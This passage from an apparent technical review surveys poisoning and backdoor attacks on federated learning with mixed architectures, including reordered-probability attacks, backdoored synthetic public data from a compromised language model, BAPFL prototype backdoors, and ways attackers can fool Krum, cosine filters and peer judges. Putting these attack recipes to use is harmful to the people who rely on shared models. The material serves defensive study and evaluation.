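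DS-FL largely withstood 10% and 20% attackers, as one would expect from sharpening, but at 30% accuracy fell substantially in all three systems. FedDF lost the least accuracy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its softmax and its server-side distillation. Their version applies softmax after averaging, so it limits the size of the label's error but does not stop attackers from changing the winning class. The comparison is also slightly unclear because FedDF's clients send parameters and the server computes the logits, so an attacker would have to produce false logits by altering its network, for instance in the last layer.

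Their defence looks for clients whose logits are unusual for a given class. The server averages each client's logits over the public examples of class $c$, clusters these averages, and assumes that the largest cluster is honest. It then measures the cosine similarity $s_{kc}$ between client $k$'s average and the centre of that cluster, and converts the similarities into weights:

$$w_k=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{e^{s_{kc}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{jc}/T}},$$

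where $C$ is the number of classes and $T$ is a temperature. With 30% attackers, this brought accuracy close to its level without an attack.

The choice of $T$ matters because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1. At $T=1$, an attacker whose logits point in exactly the opposite direction still gets about 14% as much weight as an honest client, and could offset this by multiplying its logits by ten. At $T=0.1$, its weight is practically zero.

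Different architectures could also undermine the clustering. If 60% of clients are honest but split by architecture into two clusters of 30% each, the other 40%, all attackers, form the largest cluster. The server would then use the attackers' logits as the standard for judging which clients are honest.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) included a test with different architectures in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*. Their attackers lower the probability of the class they consider most likely and raise the probabilities of plausible alternatives. Despite the paper's title, clients send probabilities rather than logits. The attack only reorders these probabilities, so checking the format of each message would not reveal it.

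The test used FedCache, in which clients share predictions on their private examples and need no public dataset. Fifty clients trained on SVHN, and 20% of them were attackers. Clients in the mixed federation used residual networks of three sizes.

| Attack | One architecture | Three architectures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.35 | 58.07 |
| Random values | 39.29 | 48.93 |
| All zeros | 39.89 | 48.74 |
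| Reordered probabilities | 38.53 | 46.63 |

The reordering attack reduced accuracy by 7.8 points with one architecture and 11.4 with three, or 17% and 20% of the original accuracy. The mixed federation was more accurate before the attack, probably because it included larger networks, and it remained more accurate under attack. The attack did only slightly more harm than sending random values, but a format check would probably stop random values and would certainly stop zeros, since neither normally adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues did not propose a defence.

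### When most clients are malicious

By 2025, tests with different architectures had become much harsher. In the *SVAFD* experiments, Wen and colleagues applied their defence to FedMD, DS-FL, FedCache and a system that exchanges average predictions for each class. Attackers could be a majority, and the experiments also allowed for a malicious server, which none of the earlier tests in this section did.

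Clients in *SVAFD* encode their predictions and split them into shares, so the server can recover only a weighted sum. The server must also prove cryptographically that it computed the sum correctly. Splitting the predictions protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from running a filter like that of Cronus on individual predictions. The defence must therefore rely on the class averages that clients report.

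With 60% malicious clients on SVHN, the success rate of most attacks fell below 20% by the end of training. In some combinations, the defended clients matched or exceeded the undefended system's accuracy without an attack. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from matching clients with similar data, which would help even if every client were honest.

The accuracy figures may also overstate performance, because Wen and colleagues report the highest average accuracy reached during training. A system that did well early and deteriorated later would still score well. They compared each system only with its undefended version, so the results do not show whether choosing similar peers works better than a robust rule.

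### Backdoors in the public data

All these tests assume that the public data are sound. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) considers a server that lacks real public data and uses a compromised language model to generate a synthetic dataset for FedMD. Some of the examples contain a trigger, such as a small mark in an image, and are labelled with a class the attacker chose. A network that learns this association behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger.

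Every client is honest in this attack. Each learns the backdoor when it first trains on the public dataset, and later training on clean private data weakens the backdoor. But the clients then exchange predictions on the same public examples. Their predictions on the triggered examples agree, so training on them reinforces the backdoor.

For CIFAR-10, the clients used the same residual network with one to three extra layers of varying width before the output, so their architectures differed only near the top. The trigger appeared in 20% of the public examples of every class except the target. The results below are for uneven private data.

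| Federation | Accuracy, clean public data | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients, five per round | 48.24 | 43.01 | 7.48 | 83.76 |
| 5 clients, all in every round | 44.06 | 39.26 | 7.67 | 87.43 |

A single malicious client that poisoned its own training data had success rates of only about 8% on the same task. The difference between this attack and poisoning the public data was less consistent on text. With five clients classifying news articles, the malicious client succeeded 41.85% of the time, while poisoning the public data succeeded 19.82% of the time.

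Li and colleagues argue that the attack would evade existing defences, but they did not test any. This is plausible for defences that detect disagreement. If all clients give a triggered picture the same wrong class, their predictions have almost no variance, so there is no outlier for Krum or the Cronus filter to detect. The check in FedGEMS would make matters worse, because it would compare predictions with the false label and discard any client that still classified the picture correctly.

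Systems that use unlabelled public data avoid this attack, since the dataset has no false labels from which clients could learn the backdoor. If the server needs labels, people could inspect a sample of the dataset. In the experiment above, about 18% of the public images had false labels, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include several. When the attacker poisoned only 5% of the examples in each non-target class, the attack still had a success rate of around 75% with evenly distributed private data. A sample of 100 would still have about a 99% chance of including at least one false label. Inspection would be harder if the generated images were ambiguous or the labels required expert knowledge.

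### Distilling from a poisoned global model

Distillation can also amplify an attack when the server still averages parameters. *HYDRA-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2024) studied two methods, FedNTD and MOON, that use distillation to keep clients with uneven data from drifting apart. As each client trains on its own data, FedNTD keeps the client's predictions for the incorrect classes close to those of the global model it received, and MOON does the same for internal features. If attackers have poisoned the global model, both methods pull honest clients towards it.

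Khan and colleagues tested this with 20% malicious clients and a server that combined parameters with the trimmed mean. All clients used the same architecture. "Plain" in the table means the same training without distillation.

| Method and data | Plain, no attack | Distillation, no attack | Plain, attack | Distillation, attack | HYDRA-FL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNTD, handwritten digits | 92.12 | 93.03 | 74.48 | 58.09 | 76.67 |
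| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, most uneven | 44.69 | 46.94 | 31.27 | 21.72 | 25.15 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, least uneven | 70.57 | 71.79 | 48.27 | 52.51 | 52.57 |
| MOON, handwritten digits | 88.02 | 91.13 | 77.55 | 72.32 | 76.65 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, most uneven | 57.76 | 58.80 | 40.90 | 39.90 | 43.60 |

Khan and colleagues found that, under attack, MOON did worse than plain training in all five settings they tried, though sometimes by less than a point. FedNTD did worse in three of six, on handwritten digits and on the two most uneven versions of CIFAR-10. They describe the amplification as inherent to this kind of distillation, but FedNTD's better results on more even data suggest that it depends on the setting. Their formal argument does not settle this, because they assume that a stronger pull towards a poisoned model raises the loss.

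HYDRA-FL, their remedy, weakens the pull on the final layer and adds one at an earlier layer, through a small extra classifier:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(y_c,y)+\frac{\beta}{b}\,\mathcal L_{\text{KD}}(y_c,y_s)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{KD}}(y_{\text{aux}},y_s).$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and $y_c$, $y_s$ and $y_{\text{aux}}$ are the outputs of the client's model, the global model and the extra classifier. The first term measures error on the client's own data, and the other two measure disagreement with the global model. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of these two terms, and $b$ reduces the weight of the one for the final layer. The idea is that early layers detect simple features such as edges, which an attack on the final output affects less. HYDRA-FL improved on ordinary distillation under attack in every setting, but on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data it was still six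 points less accurate than training without distillation.

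## FedProto: comparing class prototypes

Most methods that compare predictions need public data, which an attacker can poison. *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for public data by having clients summarise their private examples by class. A client's backbone turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final classifier turns the features into class scores. The client averages the features of all its cat images into a cat prototype, does the same for its other classes, and sends only these prototypes to the server.

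### One round of FedProto

For client $i$ and class $j$, the prototype is

$$C_i^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|D_{i,j}|}\sum_{x\in D_{i,j}}f_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is the client's backbone and $D_{i,j}$ its set of examples of that class. For each class, the server averages the prototypes of the clients that have it, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and returns the result $\bar C^{(j)}$. Each client then trains its whole network on its own data to reduce

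$$\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_j d\bigl(C_i^{(j)},\bar C^{(j)}\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second pulls the client's prototypes towards the shared ones, with $d$ measuring distance and $\lambda$ setting the strength of the pull. (The printed formula for the server's average also divides by the number of clients, although the weights already add up to 1. With ten clients this would shrink the shared prototypes to a tenth of their proper length, so it is probably a misprint.)

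The backbones can differ as long as they all produce the same number of features. The clients must also use the same set of classes, although each may have examples of only some. Messages are small. For handwritten digits, each class's prototype had 50 numbers, while the network had 21,500 parameters.

Tan and colleagues tested FedProto with 20 honest clients. On CIFAR-10, with about five classes per client, accuracy was 58.64% when clients trained alone, 75.74% with federated averaging and 77.08% with FedProto. FedProto still reached 76.94% when the clients' models differed, but the differences between the models were minor. The CIFAR-10 models were all ResNet-18 and differed only in stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, so their filters had the same shapes. They also started from the same pretrained weights, so their features probably agreed fairly well before the first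 round.

### Equal length without agreement

Backbones that start separately have no reason to agree. Suppose a client rotates all its feature vectors by a matrix $R$ and rotates its classifier's weights $V$ to match. Its class scores stay the same, because

$$(VR^{\top})(Rf(x))=Vf(x),$$

but every prototype $C$ becomes $RC$. This is the feature-space counterpart of the reordered and rescaled units that made equivalent networks look far apart in parameter space.

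Suppose seven clients classify cats and dogs using two features each. Five honest clients have learned the same features. A sixth is equally accurate, but its feature space is rotated by 90 degrees. The seventh is Byzantine and sends the same point for both classes, so clients pulled towards it would stop distinguishing cats from dogs. The server runs Krum on each class with $f=1$, scoring each vector by the sum of its squared distances to the four nearest others.

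| Client | Cat prototype | Dog prototype | Krum score, cat | Krum score, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five honest clients | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Honest client, rotated features | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 26 | 32 |
| Byzantine client | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 8 | 8 |

Krum returns the majority's prototype, as does the median. MultiKrum, averaging the six best vectors, would drop the honest client and keep the attacker.

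This is a mild case because five clients agree. If three honest clients sent (2, 0) for cats and the other three sent (0, 2), each would score 10 and the attacker would still score 8. Krum would then choose the false prototype, (1, 1), which would also be the median.

Some honest clients send the same prototypes as an attacker would, so no rule that uses only one round of prototypes can tell them apart. Suppose the sixth client is honest but has learned the two features in the opposite order, so it sends (0, 2) for cats and (2, 0) for dogs. An attacker that has the majority's features but swaps its labels sends the same vectors.

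Training has to create the agreement, and the second term of the loss is there to do it. Suppose each honest client moves its prototype a fraction $s$ of the way to the shared one in every round. The difference between clients $i$ and $k$ becomes

$$\bigl[(1-s)C_i+s\bar C\bigr]-\bigl[(1-s)C_k+s\bar C\bigr]=(1-s)(C_i-C_k).$$

With $s=0.2$, the distance falls to about 11% of its original value after ten rounds. The rotated client benefits even if the server excludes its contribution, since it still receives the shared prototypes and can move towards them. In real networks the distance won't shrink this smoothly, because the classification error also affects the features.

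The shared prototype $\bar C$ cancels out of the difference, so honest clients' prototypes converge wherever it lies, even where attackers have put it. A server could wait for the honest prototypes to converge before filtering, but attackers' uploads would then go unfiltered while the shared prototypes were settling.

### From two backbones to eight

In *FedHPro*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well alignment works across very different networks, using CIFAR-100 with honest clients and unevenly divided data. They pooled every backbone's output to 512 features. The smallest mixture combined a four-layer convolutional network with ResNet-18. The largest added GoogleNet, MobileNetV2 and four more residual networks with up to 101 layers, for a total of eight backbones.

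| Method | 2 backbones | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto | 40.28 | 35.54 | 33.40 | 25.96 |
| FedTGP | 46.54 | 42.36 | 42.08 | 35.59 |
| FedSA | 46.91 | 45.26 | 44.85 | 37.06 |
| FedHPro | 48.71 | 47.85 | 47.32 | 42.63 |

FedProto's accuracy fell by 14 points, more than a third, when the number of backbones rose from two to eight. FedTGP and FedSA, which learn or refine the shared prototypes instead of just averaging them, lost 10 or 11 points. Wang and colleagues blame semantic drift, in which the clients' prototypes for a class stop representing the same thing. This is plausible, but the mixtures also contain different networks, some of which may learn less well from the clients' data. Results for the same networks trained alone would have helped separate the two causes.

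In this test, the server also averaged the clients' final classifiers, which FedProto does not normally do. Sharing a classifier makes rotation less likely but still possible. With 100 classes and 512 features, the class scores depend on at most 100 directions in feature space, so backbones can differ in at least 412 others without affecting their predictions.

FedHPro itself loses only six points. Its clients send the server gradients, averaged by class, that measure how the classification error would change if their features moved. The server adjusts five learned vectors per class until they produce a similar average gradient in the shared classifier. Because the server takes a plain average of the clients' gradients, one Byzantine client could control the direction that the vectors are adjusted to match.

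Prototypes alone may also carry too little information. On a mixture of four digit datasets, with all clients using the same architecture, FedProto reached 74.09% accuracy when clients exchanged only prototypes. Federated averaging reached 78.82%, and exchanging both prototypes and parameters reached 80.41%. Clients with different backbones can't exchange all their parameters, so they would have to exchange only prototypes or share only a classifier.

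### A filter based on direction

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of combining prototypes that is meant to be robust to attackers. Each client scales its prototypes to length 1, which limits its influence on the average. The method averages the prototypes for each class and computes the cosine $s_i$ between client $i$'s prototype and that average. The client's weight is $s_i$ if $s_i$ exceeds a threshold $\chi$, and zero otherwise. Two servers that must not collude carry out the calculation on encrypted prototypes, so neither sees an individual client's contribution.

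All 20 clients used the same architecture and starting weights. The attackers corrupted their training images or labels and otherwise followed the protocol. The table gives the honest clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers corrupted their images and each client had about three classes.

| Aggregation | 10% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, any length | 80.97 | 78.00 |
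| Plain average, length 1 | 81.66 | 80.74 |
| Cosine weights, $\chi=0$ | 83.59 | 83.05 |

The filter helps, but it had little damage to prevent. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high even when 60% or 80% of clients were malicious, and explain that honest clients learn mostly from their own data. In a similar experiment by Tan and colleagues, clients with about three classes reached 79.72% accuracy without federation.

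The same effect exaggerates the advantage of Zhang and colleagues' method over Krum, which they applied to model updates rather than prototypes. With 20% malicious clients and three classes per client, their method beat Krum by 20.5 points. The lead shrank to 5.9 points with six classes per client, which makes each client's own task harder.

Their loss also uses the cosine instead of a distance. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, replacing the shared prototypes can raise a client's loss by at most $2\lambda$, whatever the attackers send. At the default $\lambda=1$ this limit is loose, because guessing at random among ten classes gives a classification loss of only about 2.3. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers the limit, but clients then learn less from each other. In the experiments, a larger $\lambda$ helped slightly with 20% or 40% malicious clients and tended to hurt with 60% or 80%.

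With different backbones, the filter could penalise the wrong client. In the example with seven clients, the attacker's cat prototype has a cosine of 0.88 with the average, while the honest client's rotated prototype has 0.29. At $\chi=0$, the attacker would get three times the honest client's weight. At $\chi=0.5$, one of the thresholds in the experiments, the honest client would get no weight. *Robust-PFedproto* (2025) offers another, three-stage defence against data poisoning and reports strong robustness on four image datasets.

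### Backdoors through shared prototypes

*BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, September 2025) studied backdoor triggers, since corrupting data is a fairly crude attack. Ordinary backdoor attacks did poorly against prototype exchange. On handwritten digits, they succeeded more than 80% of the time when clients shared parameters, but only about 10% to 20% of the time when clients shared prototypes.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. False prototypes influence only an honest client's backbone, while its final classifier keeps learning from clean private data. Some honest clients also have no examples of the class the attacker wants, so their classifiers never learn to predict it. When the experimenters gave every client examples of that class, the attack succeeded more often.

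The BAPFL attack manipulates both the shared prototypes and the images compared with them. Malicious clients send prototypes that push the shared ones away from the features of triggered images, and honest clients then train toward the shifted prototypes. The malicious clients also tune a separate trigger for each target class, so that a triggered image produces features close to that class's shared prototype. The false prototypes are hard to filter because they have ordinary lengths and need not point in an unusual direction.

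The tests had 20 clients, with one architecture per dataset. The table compares the attack's success rate against FedProto with that of DBA, an older attack that splits a trigger among several clients.

| Dataset | DBA, 10% malicious | BAPFL, 10% | BAPFL, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 38.52 | 87.14 | 91.08 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 11.71 | 87.39 | 89.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.25 | 77.38 | 82.00 |

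Two malicious clients were therefore enough for the attack to work. Accuracy on clean images was close to its level under the older attacks, though usually a few points lower on CIFAR-10. Both parts of the attack contributed to its success. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, adding the false prototypes to DBA raised its success rate to 45.64%, and the tuned triggers accounted for the rest.

The rates are surprisingly high given the second reason for resistance. Honest clients had about five of the ten classes, so they would often have lacked the attacker's target class. Either the results count only targets a client had learned, or clients classified images by the nearest shared prototype, which makes every class available.

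These tests included only one defence, *FedPD*, which Tan, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed against backdoors. It combines prototypes according to cosine similarity and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. BAPFL remained effective against it on MNIST. FedPD lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points, to 65.11%, when 10% of clients were malicious, and by 12 points, to 79.40%, when 40% were.

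### Krum and the median on prototypes

Krum and the median need vectors of the same length, and the prototypes for a class meet that condition. They also need honest vectors to lie close together, which is harder to guarantee. If clients share a pretrained backbone, honest prototypes may be fairly close from the first round. With unrelated backbones, they can only be close once training has aligned them, and the FedHPro results suggest that alignment gets harder as the mix of architectures grows. Applying Krum to prototypes therefore makes some sense late in training among similar networks, but not in the early rounds of a mixed federation.

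No one appears to have tested Krum or the median on prototypes from different backbones under attack. BAPFL would be a hard test even with one backbone, because the honest prototypes gradually move towards the manipulated ones, which makes the manipulated ones look more normal.

The honest majority must also hold separately for each class. If 20 clients each have three of ten classes, an average class has six contributors, so the median tolerates two attackers and Krum one. Attackers can also claim to have every class. If five of the 20 clients do so, they outnumber the honest contributors to an average class, because the other 15 clients provide only 4.5 prototypes for it. Sparse classes are a weakness even without attackers. *FedRE* (2025) suggests that FedProto did relatively poorly on very uneven data because too few clients shared each class. Requiring a minimum number of contributors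 per class would keep attackers from taking over rare classes, but clients would then get no help with those classes.

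## RHFL, Bristle and zkBKD: clients that score their peers by behaviour

Krum, the median and the Cronus filter compare each client with the others, so they need an honest majority. A client with its own labelled data doesn't need one, because it can test a peer's model on that data and set the peer's weight according to the results. The test works for any architecture, and a client surrounded by attackers could use it to reject them all. The score's reliability depends on whose data the test uses, who computes the score and what an attacker can fake.

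### Clients that report on themselves

In 2022 Fang and Ye, in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients*, introduced RHFL, a system for clients that have different architectures and some wrong labels in their private data. As in Cronus, clients learn from one another's predictions on an unlabelled public dataset. RHFL also gives each client $k$ a confidence score, based on its average loss $L_k$ on its own private data:

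$$F_k=\frac{1}{L_k}\bigl(L_k^{\text{previous}}-L_k\bigr).$$

A low loss suggests that the client's labels are accurate, and a rapid fall suggests that its model learns efficiently. With $K$ clients, the scores become weights $W_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{K-1}+\eta\,\frac{F_k}{\sum_j F_j},\qquad W_k=\frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much confidence matters.

Fang and Ye tested four clients, each with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a different network: residual networks of ten and twelve layers, and two compact networks for mobile devices, ShuffleNet and MobileNetV2. The public images came from CIFAR-100. No client was malicious, but 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong, swapped for either a similar class or a random one. The table gives average accuracy. In the last two columns, clients also used a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

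| Wrong labels | Training alone | Exchange, equal weights | Exchange, confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, similar class | 73.99 | 75.18 | 74.76 |
| 10%, random class | 72.88 | 74.64 | 75.79 |
| 20%, similar class | 68.90 | 70.96 | 73.32 |
| 20%, random class | 67.80 | 73.35 | 73.26 |

The weights improved results in two settings and slightly worsened them in the other two, for an average gain of 0.75 points. The less sensitive loss mattered more. Without it, exchanging predictions was worse than training alone in all four settings.

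One reason for the small effect may be that the weights vary too little to restrain an attacker much. With four clients and $\eta=0.5$, the value in these experiments, a client with all the confidence gets a weight of 0.35 and the others get 0.22 each, provided that no client's loss is rising.

An attacker would not necessarily get a low score, because each client measures its own loss and could report a false number. Even an accurate report might not lower the attacker's score, because a network that has learned to call every cat a dog has a low loss on private data in which every cat is labelled "dog".

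In 2023 Fang, Ye and Yang, in *Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning under Data Corruption*, replaced the private loss with a test on public images. They argue that comparing the training losses of different architectures is unfair, an objection that applies to RHFL as well. Their system, AugHFL, is for clients whose private images suffer from noise, blur or similar damage. It makes two randomly corrupted copies of the public dataset for each client and measures how much the client's predictions change:

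$$R_k=\frac{1}{D(f_k'\,\Vert\,f_k)+D(f_k''\,\Vert\,f_k)},\qquad W_k=\frac{R_k}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

Here $f_k$ denotes the client's predictions on the original images, and $f_k'$ and $f_k''$ denote its predictions on the corrupted copies. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The experiments used the same four architectures, again without attackers. The table gives accuracy on corrupted test images.

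| Private images corrupted | Training alone | Exchange, equal weights | Exchange, reliability weights | Full AugHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.38 | 63.45 | 64.88 | 71.21 |
| Half | 58.01 | 56.08 | 56.82 | 68.52 |
| All | 58.10 | 57.71 | 56.45 | 70.03 |

The weights changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The large gains in the last column came from having clients also train on artificially distorted copies of their private images and learn to give the same answer for every copy of an image. A client could do this without peers, but Fang and colleagues did not test that, so it is unclear how much the exchange contributed.

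Steady predictions are also easy for an attacker to produce. If a model answers "ship" to every image, its predictions never change, so its divergence is zero and its reliability infinite. An attacker could use a model that is almost this steady. If three honest clients each have a total divergence of 0.5 and the attacker has 0.005, the attacker gets 97% of the weight. The images are public, so a server could recompute the scores, but it would find nothing wrong because the attacker's predictions are in fact steady.

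Both papers also print a final formula in which each client multiplies its own learning step by its own weight. A low score would then reduce how much a client learns from its peers but leave its influence on them unchanged. Since both papers describe the weights as reducing the contribution of unreliable clients, the formula is probably a misprint.

### A server that tests the models itself

A client cannot misreport its model's predictions if the server computes them. In *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), clients send whole models, which the server runs on its own unlabelled images. For every image and class, the server sorts the clients' logits and notes which client supplied the median. A client's score is its share of these medians. With 10,000 images and ten classes, the server counts 100,000 medians, and a client that has added heavy noise to its parameters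 supplies almost none.

The server then averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client by its score, adjusted for the size of its dataset. Finally, it trains the averaged model to reproduce the median logits.

Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on handwritten digits with 30 clients, all training the same three-layer network. Attackers either added noise to their parameters or trained with every label set to zero. The table gives error rates for the most uneven split of the data.

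| Attackers | Mean | Median | MultiKrum | FedRAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.13 | 81.15 | 40.93 | 9.38 |
| Ten adding noise | 90.10 | 69.22 | 90.03 | 12.63 |
| Ten with false labels | 38.09 | 90.08 | 60.78 | 13.09 |
| Five of each | 89.62 | 89.10 | 89.82 | 10.95 |

The median and MultiKrum, which compare parameters, did badly on this data even without attackers. FedRAD did almost as well as the mean when all clients were honest and far better than the mean under attack.

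FedRAD still needs an honest majority. Its images have no labels, so the server can measure how close a client's predictions are to the middle of the group, but not whether they are correct.

It also scores what a model does but averages the model's parameters, so a client can corrupt the average without changing its own predictions. Say five clients have all learned network A from the earlier toy example, and one of them multiplies its first unit's incoming weight by 1,000 and divides the outgoing weight by 1,000. All five models still return the same outputs, so their predictions give no reason to score the attacker lower. But if the server averages the parameters with equal weights, that unit has an incoming weight of 602.4 and an outgoing weight of 0.8. For positive x, the averaged model returns about 482x instead of 3x.

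The distillation step might repair some of this damage, but probably not all of it. Sturluson and colleagues also tried median distillation starting from a plain average that ten noisy clients had ruined, and the error rate was still at least 81%. None of their attackers used rescaling.

The scoring could be extended to different architectures if the server corrected for differences in the scale of their logits, but the averaging could not.

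### Peers that test one another

*Bristle* (Verbraeken, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2021) describes a system for phones that exchange models directly, without a server. All peers start from the same pretrained network and freeze everything except the output layer, which they train and exchange. Since every output layer takes the same features as input, the layers correspond coordinate by coordinate. This requires identical frozen layers and output layers of the same shape, so Bristle does not support mixed architectures.

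A peer that receives many output layers first chooses which ones to test, mainly to save computation. It sorts them by their distance from its own into three equal groups and samples from each, taking fractions of $(1-\alpha)^2$, $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha^2$ from the near, middle and far groups. At the default $\alpha=0.4$ these are 36%, 48% and 16%. The peer samples from all three groups rather than taking only the nearest layers because Verbraeken and colleagues found that a malicious layer can be closer than an honest one.

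The peer then tests each chosen layer on private examples that it has kept out of training. For every class $c$ of which it has enough examples, it computes an F1 score $F_c$, which is high only if the model finds most examples of the class and rarely assigns other examples to it. If the received layer scores worse than the peer's own on that class, its weight for the class is zero. Otherwise, with the default settings, the weight is

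$$w_c=r\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{10}{1+e^{-s_c/100}}-4\right),\qquad s_c=\bigl(10\,(F_c-F_c^{\text{own}})\bigr)^3.$$

The factor $r$ is the average of the layer's three best F1 scores minus their standard deviation, so a layer that does well on one class and badly on others gets less weight. If the peer's own score is 0.5 and $r=1$, a layer that also scores 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one that scores 0.9 gets about 2.5.

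The peer uses these weights to average the parameters for each class separately, so it can adopt the part of a layer that recognises sevens and ignore the part that recognises threes.

Bristle was tested against attackers, but all peers used the same architecture. Ten peers learned to recognise handwritten digits, and by default half of the peers were Byzantine. When every peer had examples of all ten digits, Bristle converged to about 95% accuracy despite false labels, added noise and two attacks designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean. When each peer had examples of only four digits, Bristle reached 2.3 times the accuracy of the most attack-resistant competitors.

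The comparison with Mozi, a competitor, shows the value of scoring each class separately. Mozi also tests models on a peer's own data but judges each model as a whole. It resisted the attackers, but its peers never learned to recognise digits missing from their own data.

The tests can be very small. *BRISTLE* (Verbraeken, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists five test images per class, while the paper lists ten. If an attacker's model misclassifies 10% of a class, five images will reveal no error 59% of the time, and ten images 35% of the time.

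The method also assumes that examples of a class look alike for all peers. If one peer's sevens have a crossbar and another's do not, each may reject the other's model even though both peers are honest. Verbraeken suggests accepting models that do slightly worse than the peer's own, but acknowledges that this would weaken the defence. The thesis does not cover hidden triggers, which a test on ordinary images would not reveal.

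A federation with mixed architectures could keep Bristle's test and replace the averaging with distillation. But the client scoring a peer would then need either the peer's whole model, which reveals its architecture, or the peer's predictions on the client's private examples, which means sending those examples to the peer. Testing on public data would avoid both problems.

### What a judge cannot test

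Bristle cannot directly score classes that are missing from a peer's data, so it sums $s_c$ over the classes the peer does have and puts the total into the same formula. This assumes that a layer that does well on familiar classes will also do well on unfamiliar ones.

This can fail when a judge has examples of classes A and B only. Suppose it receives one model from an honest specialist in C and D, and another from an attacker whose model is good at everything except C. The table gives each model's accuracy.

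| Model | A | B | C | D | Average on A and B | Average on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Honest specialist | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Attacker | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 67.5 |

The judge rates the attacker at 90% and the specialist at zero, although only the specialist could teach it to recognise C.

Scoring each class separately does not help here, because the judge has no score for C. With the percentages as F1 scores, Bristle's formula gives the attacker a weight of 0.9 for all four classes and the specialist a weight of zero. The attack is also easy to carry out on an output layer, because the attacker only has to lower the model's output for C on every image, which doesn't affect how the model classifies A and B.

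The Bristle experiments did not test this kind of attack. Attackers who used false labels relabelled every digit as the next one, so they also misclassified digits the judge knew. Each peer had data for four consecutive digits and shared at least one digit with six of the nine others, so knowledge of an unfamiliar digit could spread through peers with overlapping data. Accuracy was lower when each peer had only two digits.

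(The printed algorithm is even harsher on specialists. It sets $s_c$ to minus infinity whenever a received layer does worse than the judge's own on a class, so one weak familiar class would reduce the weight for all unfamiliar classes to zero. The peers did learn digits they lacked, so the software was probably more lenient.)

An attacker would need to know which classes a judge has. Verbraeken proposes a protocol for finding out how much peers' classes overlap, but warns that an attacker with enough identities and time could use it to learn exactly which classes a peer has.

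A shared, labelled test set that covers all four classes would reveal the attacker's failure on C. But the judge would still have to score each class separately, because the attacker's overall average is higher than the specialist's. FedGEMS uses labelled public data in a similar way, although many federations have no such data.

If attackers know which images are in the test set, they can answer those correctly and give false answers elsewhere. To prevent this, the server could hide the test images among other public images. With 25 hidden images of class C, an attacker that falsified 5% of its answers on C would escape detection about 28% of the time, though it would do less damage than one that falsified them all.

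Keeping a history of scores makes them less noisy, at least if the judge uses new test examples each time. However, a hundred rounds of tests on A and B provide no information about C. The specialist's average would still be zero and the attacker's 90%. Carrying weights across rounds, as ExpGuard does, would only reinforce the mistake. A history would be useful if the judge later obtained examples of C, because it could then retest saved models.

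A judge can also limit the damage by keeping a large weight on its own model, but this mainly protects the classes it already knows. For example, when shown a picture of class C, the judge's own model might assign a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while the attacker's model assigns 1 to D. If the two models have equal weight, D wins with 0.5. If the judge raises its own weight to 70%, A wins instead, which is also wrong. At that weight, the specialist's correct answer would lose to A too.

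It would be more cautious to treat an untested class as unknown than to guess from the other classes. In Bristle, a peer could use its scores for A and B but take the median of the received parameters for C and D. The specialist would then count as much as the attacker on C. But the judging peer would again need an honest majority, and that majority would have to have learned C, since honest peers without examples of C would contribute untrained parameters.

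### What a cryptographic proof can add

Other clients may have the data that a judge lacks, but the judge then has to trust what they report. *Securing blockchain-based distributed learning for heterogeneous clients through knowledge distillation* (Nkamdjin Njike, Hoang and Schulte, 2025) addresses this problem with zkBKD, a system for clients with different architectures, some of them malicious. Clients use a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly, to find peers whose models perform well. They check cryptographic proofs of the knowledge those peers share and vote to remove malicious clients.

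In experiments with four architectures and two datasets, average accuracy was 25.71% higher than when clients trained alone, a relative gain that would take a client from 60% to about 75%. The gain reached 103.35% for a very small residual network, roughly doubling its accuracy. These figures measure the benefit of collaboration, not resistance to attack. Nkamdjin Njike and colleagues conclude from a security analysis that the system prevents poisoning and collusion.

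That conclusion depends on what the proofs cover. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show others that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In zkBKD the proofs are meant to ensure the "correctness" of shared knowledge, but the paper's abstract does not define that term, which could refer to several guarantees.

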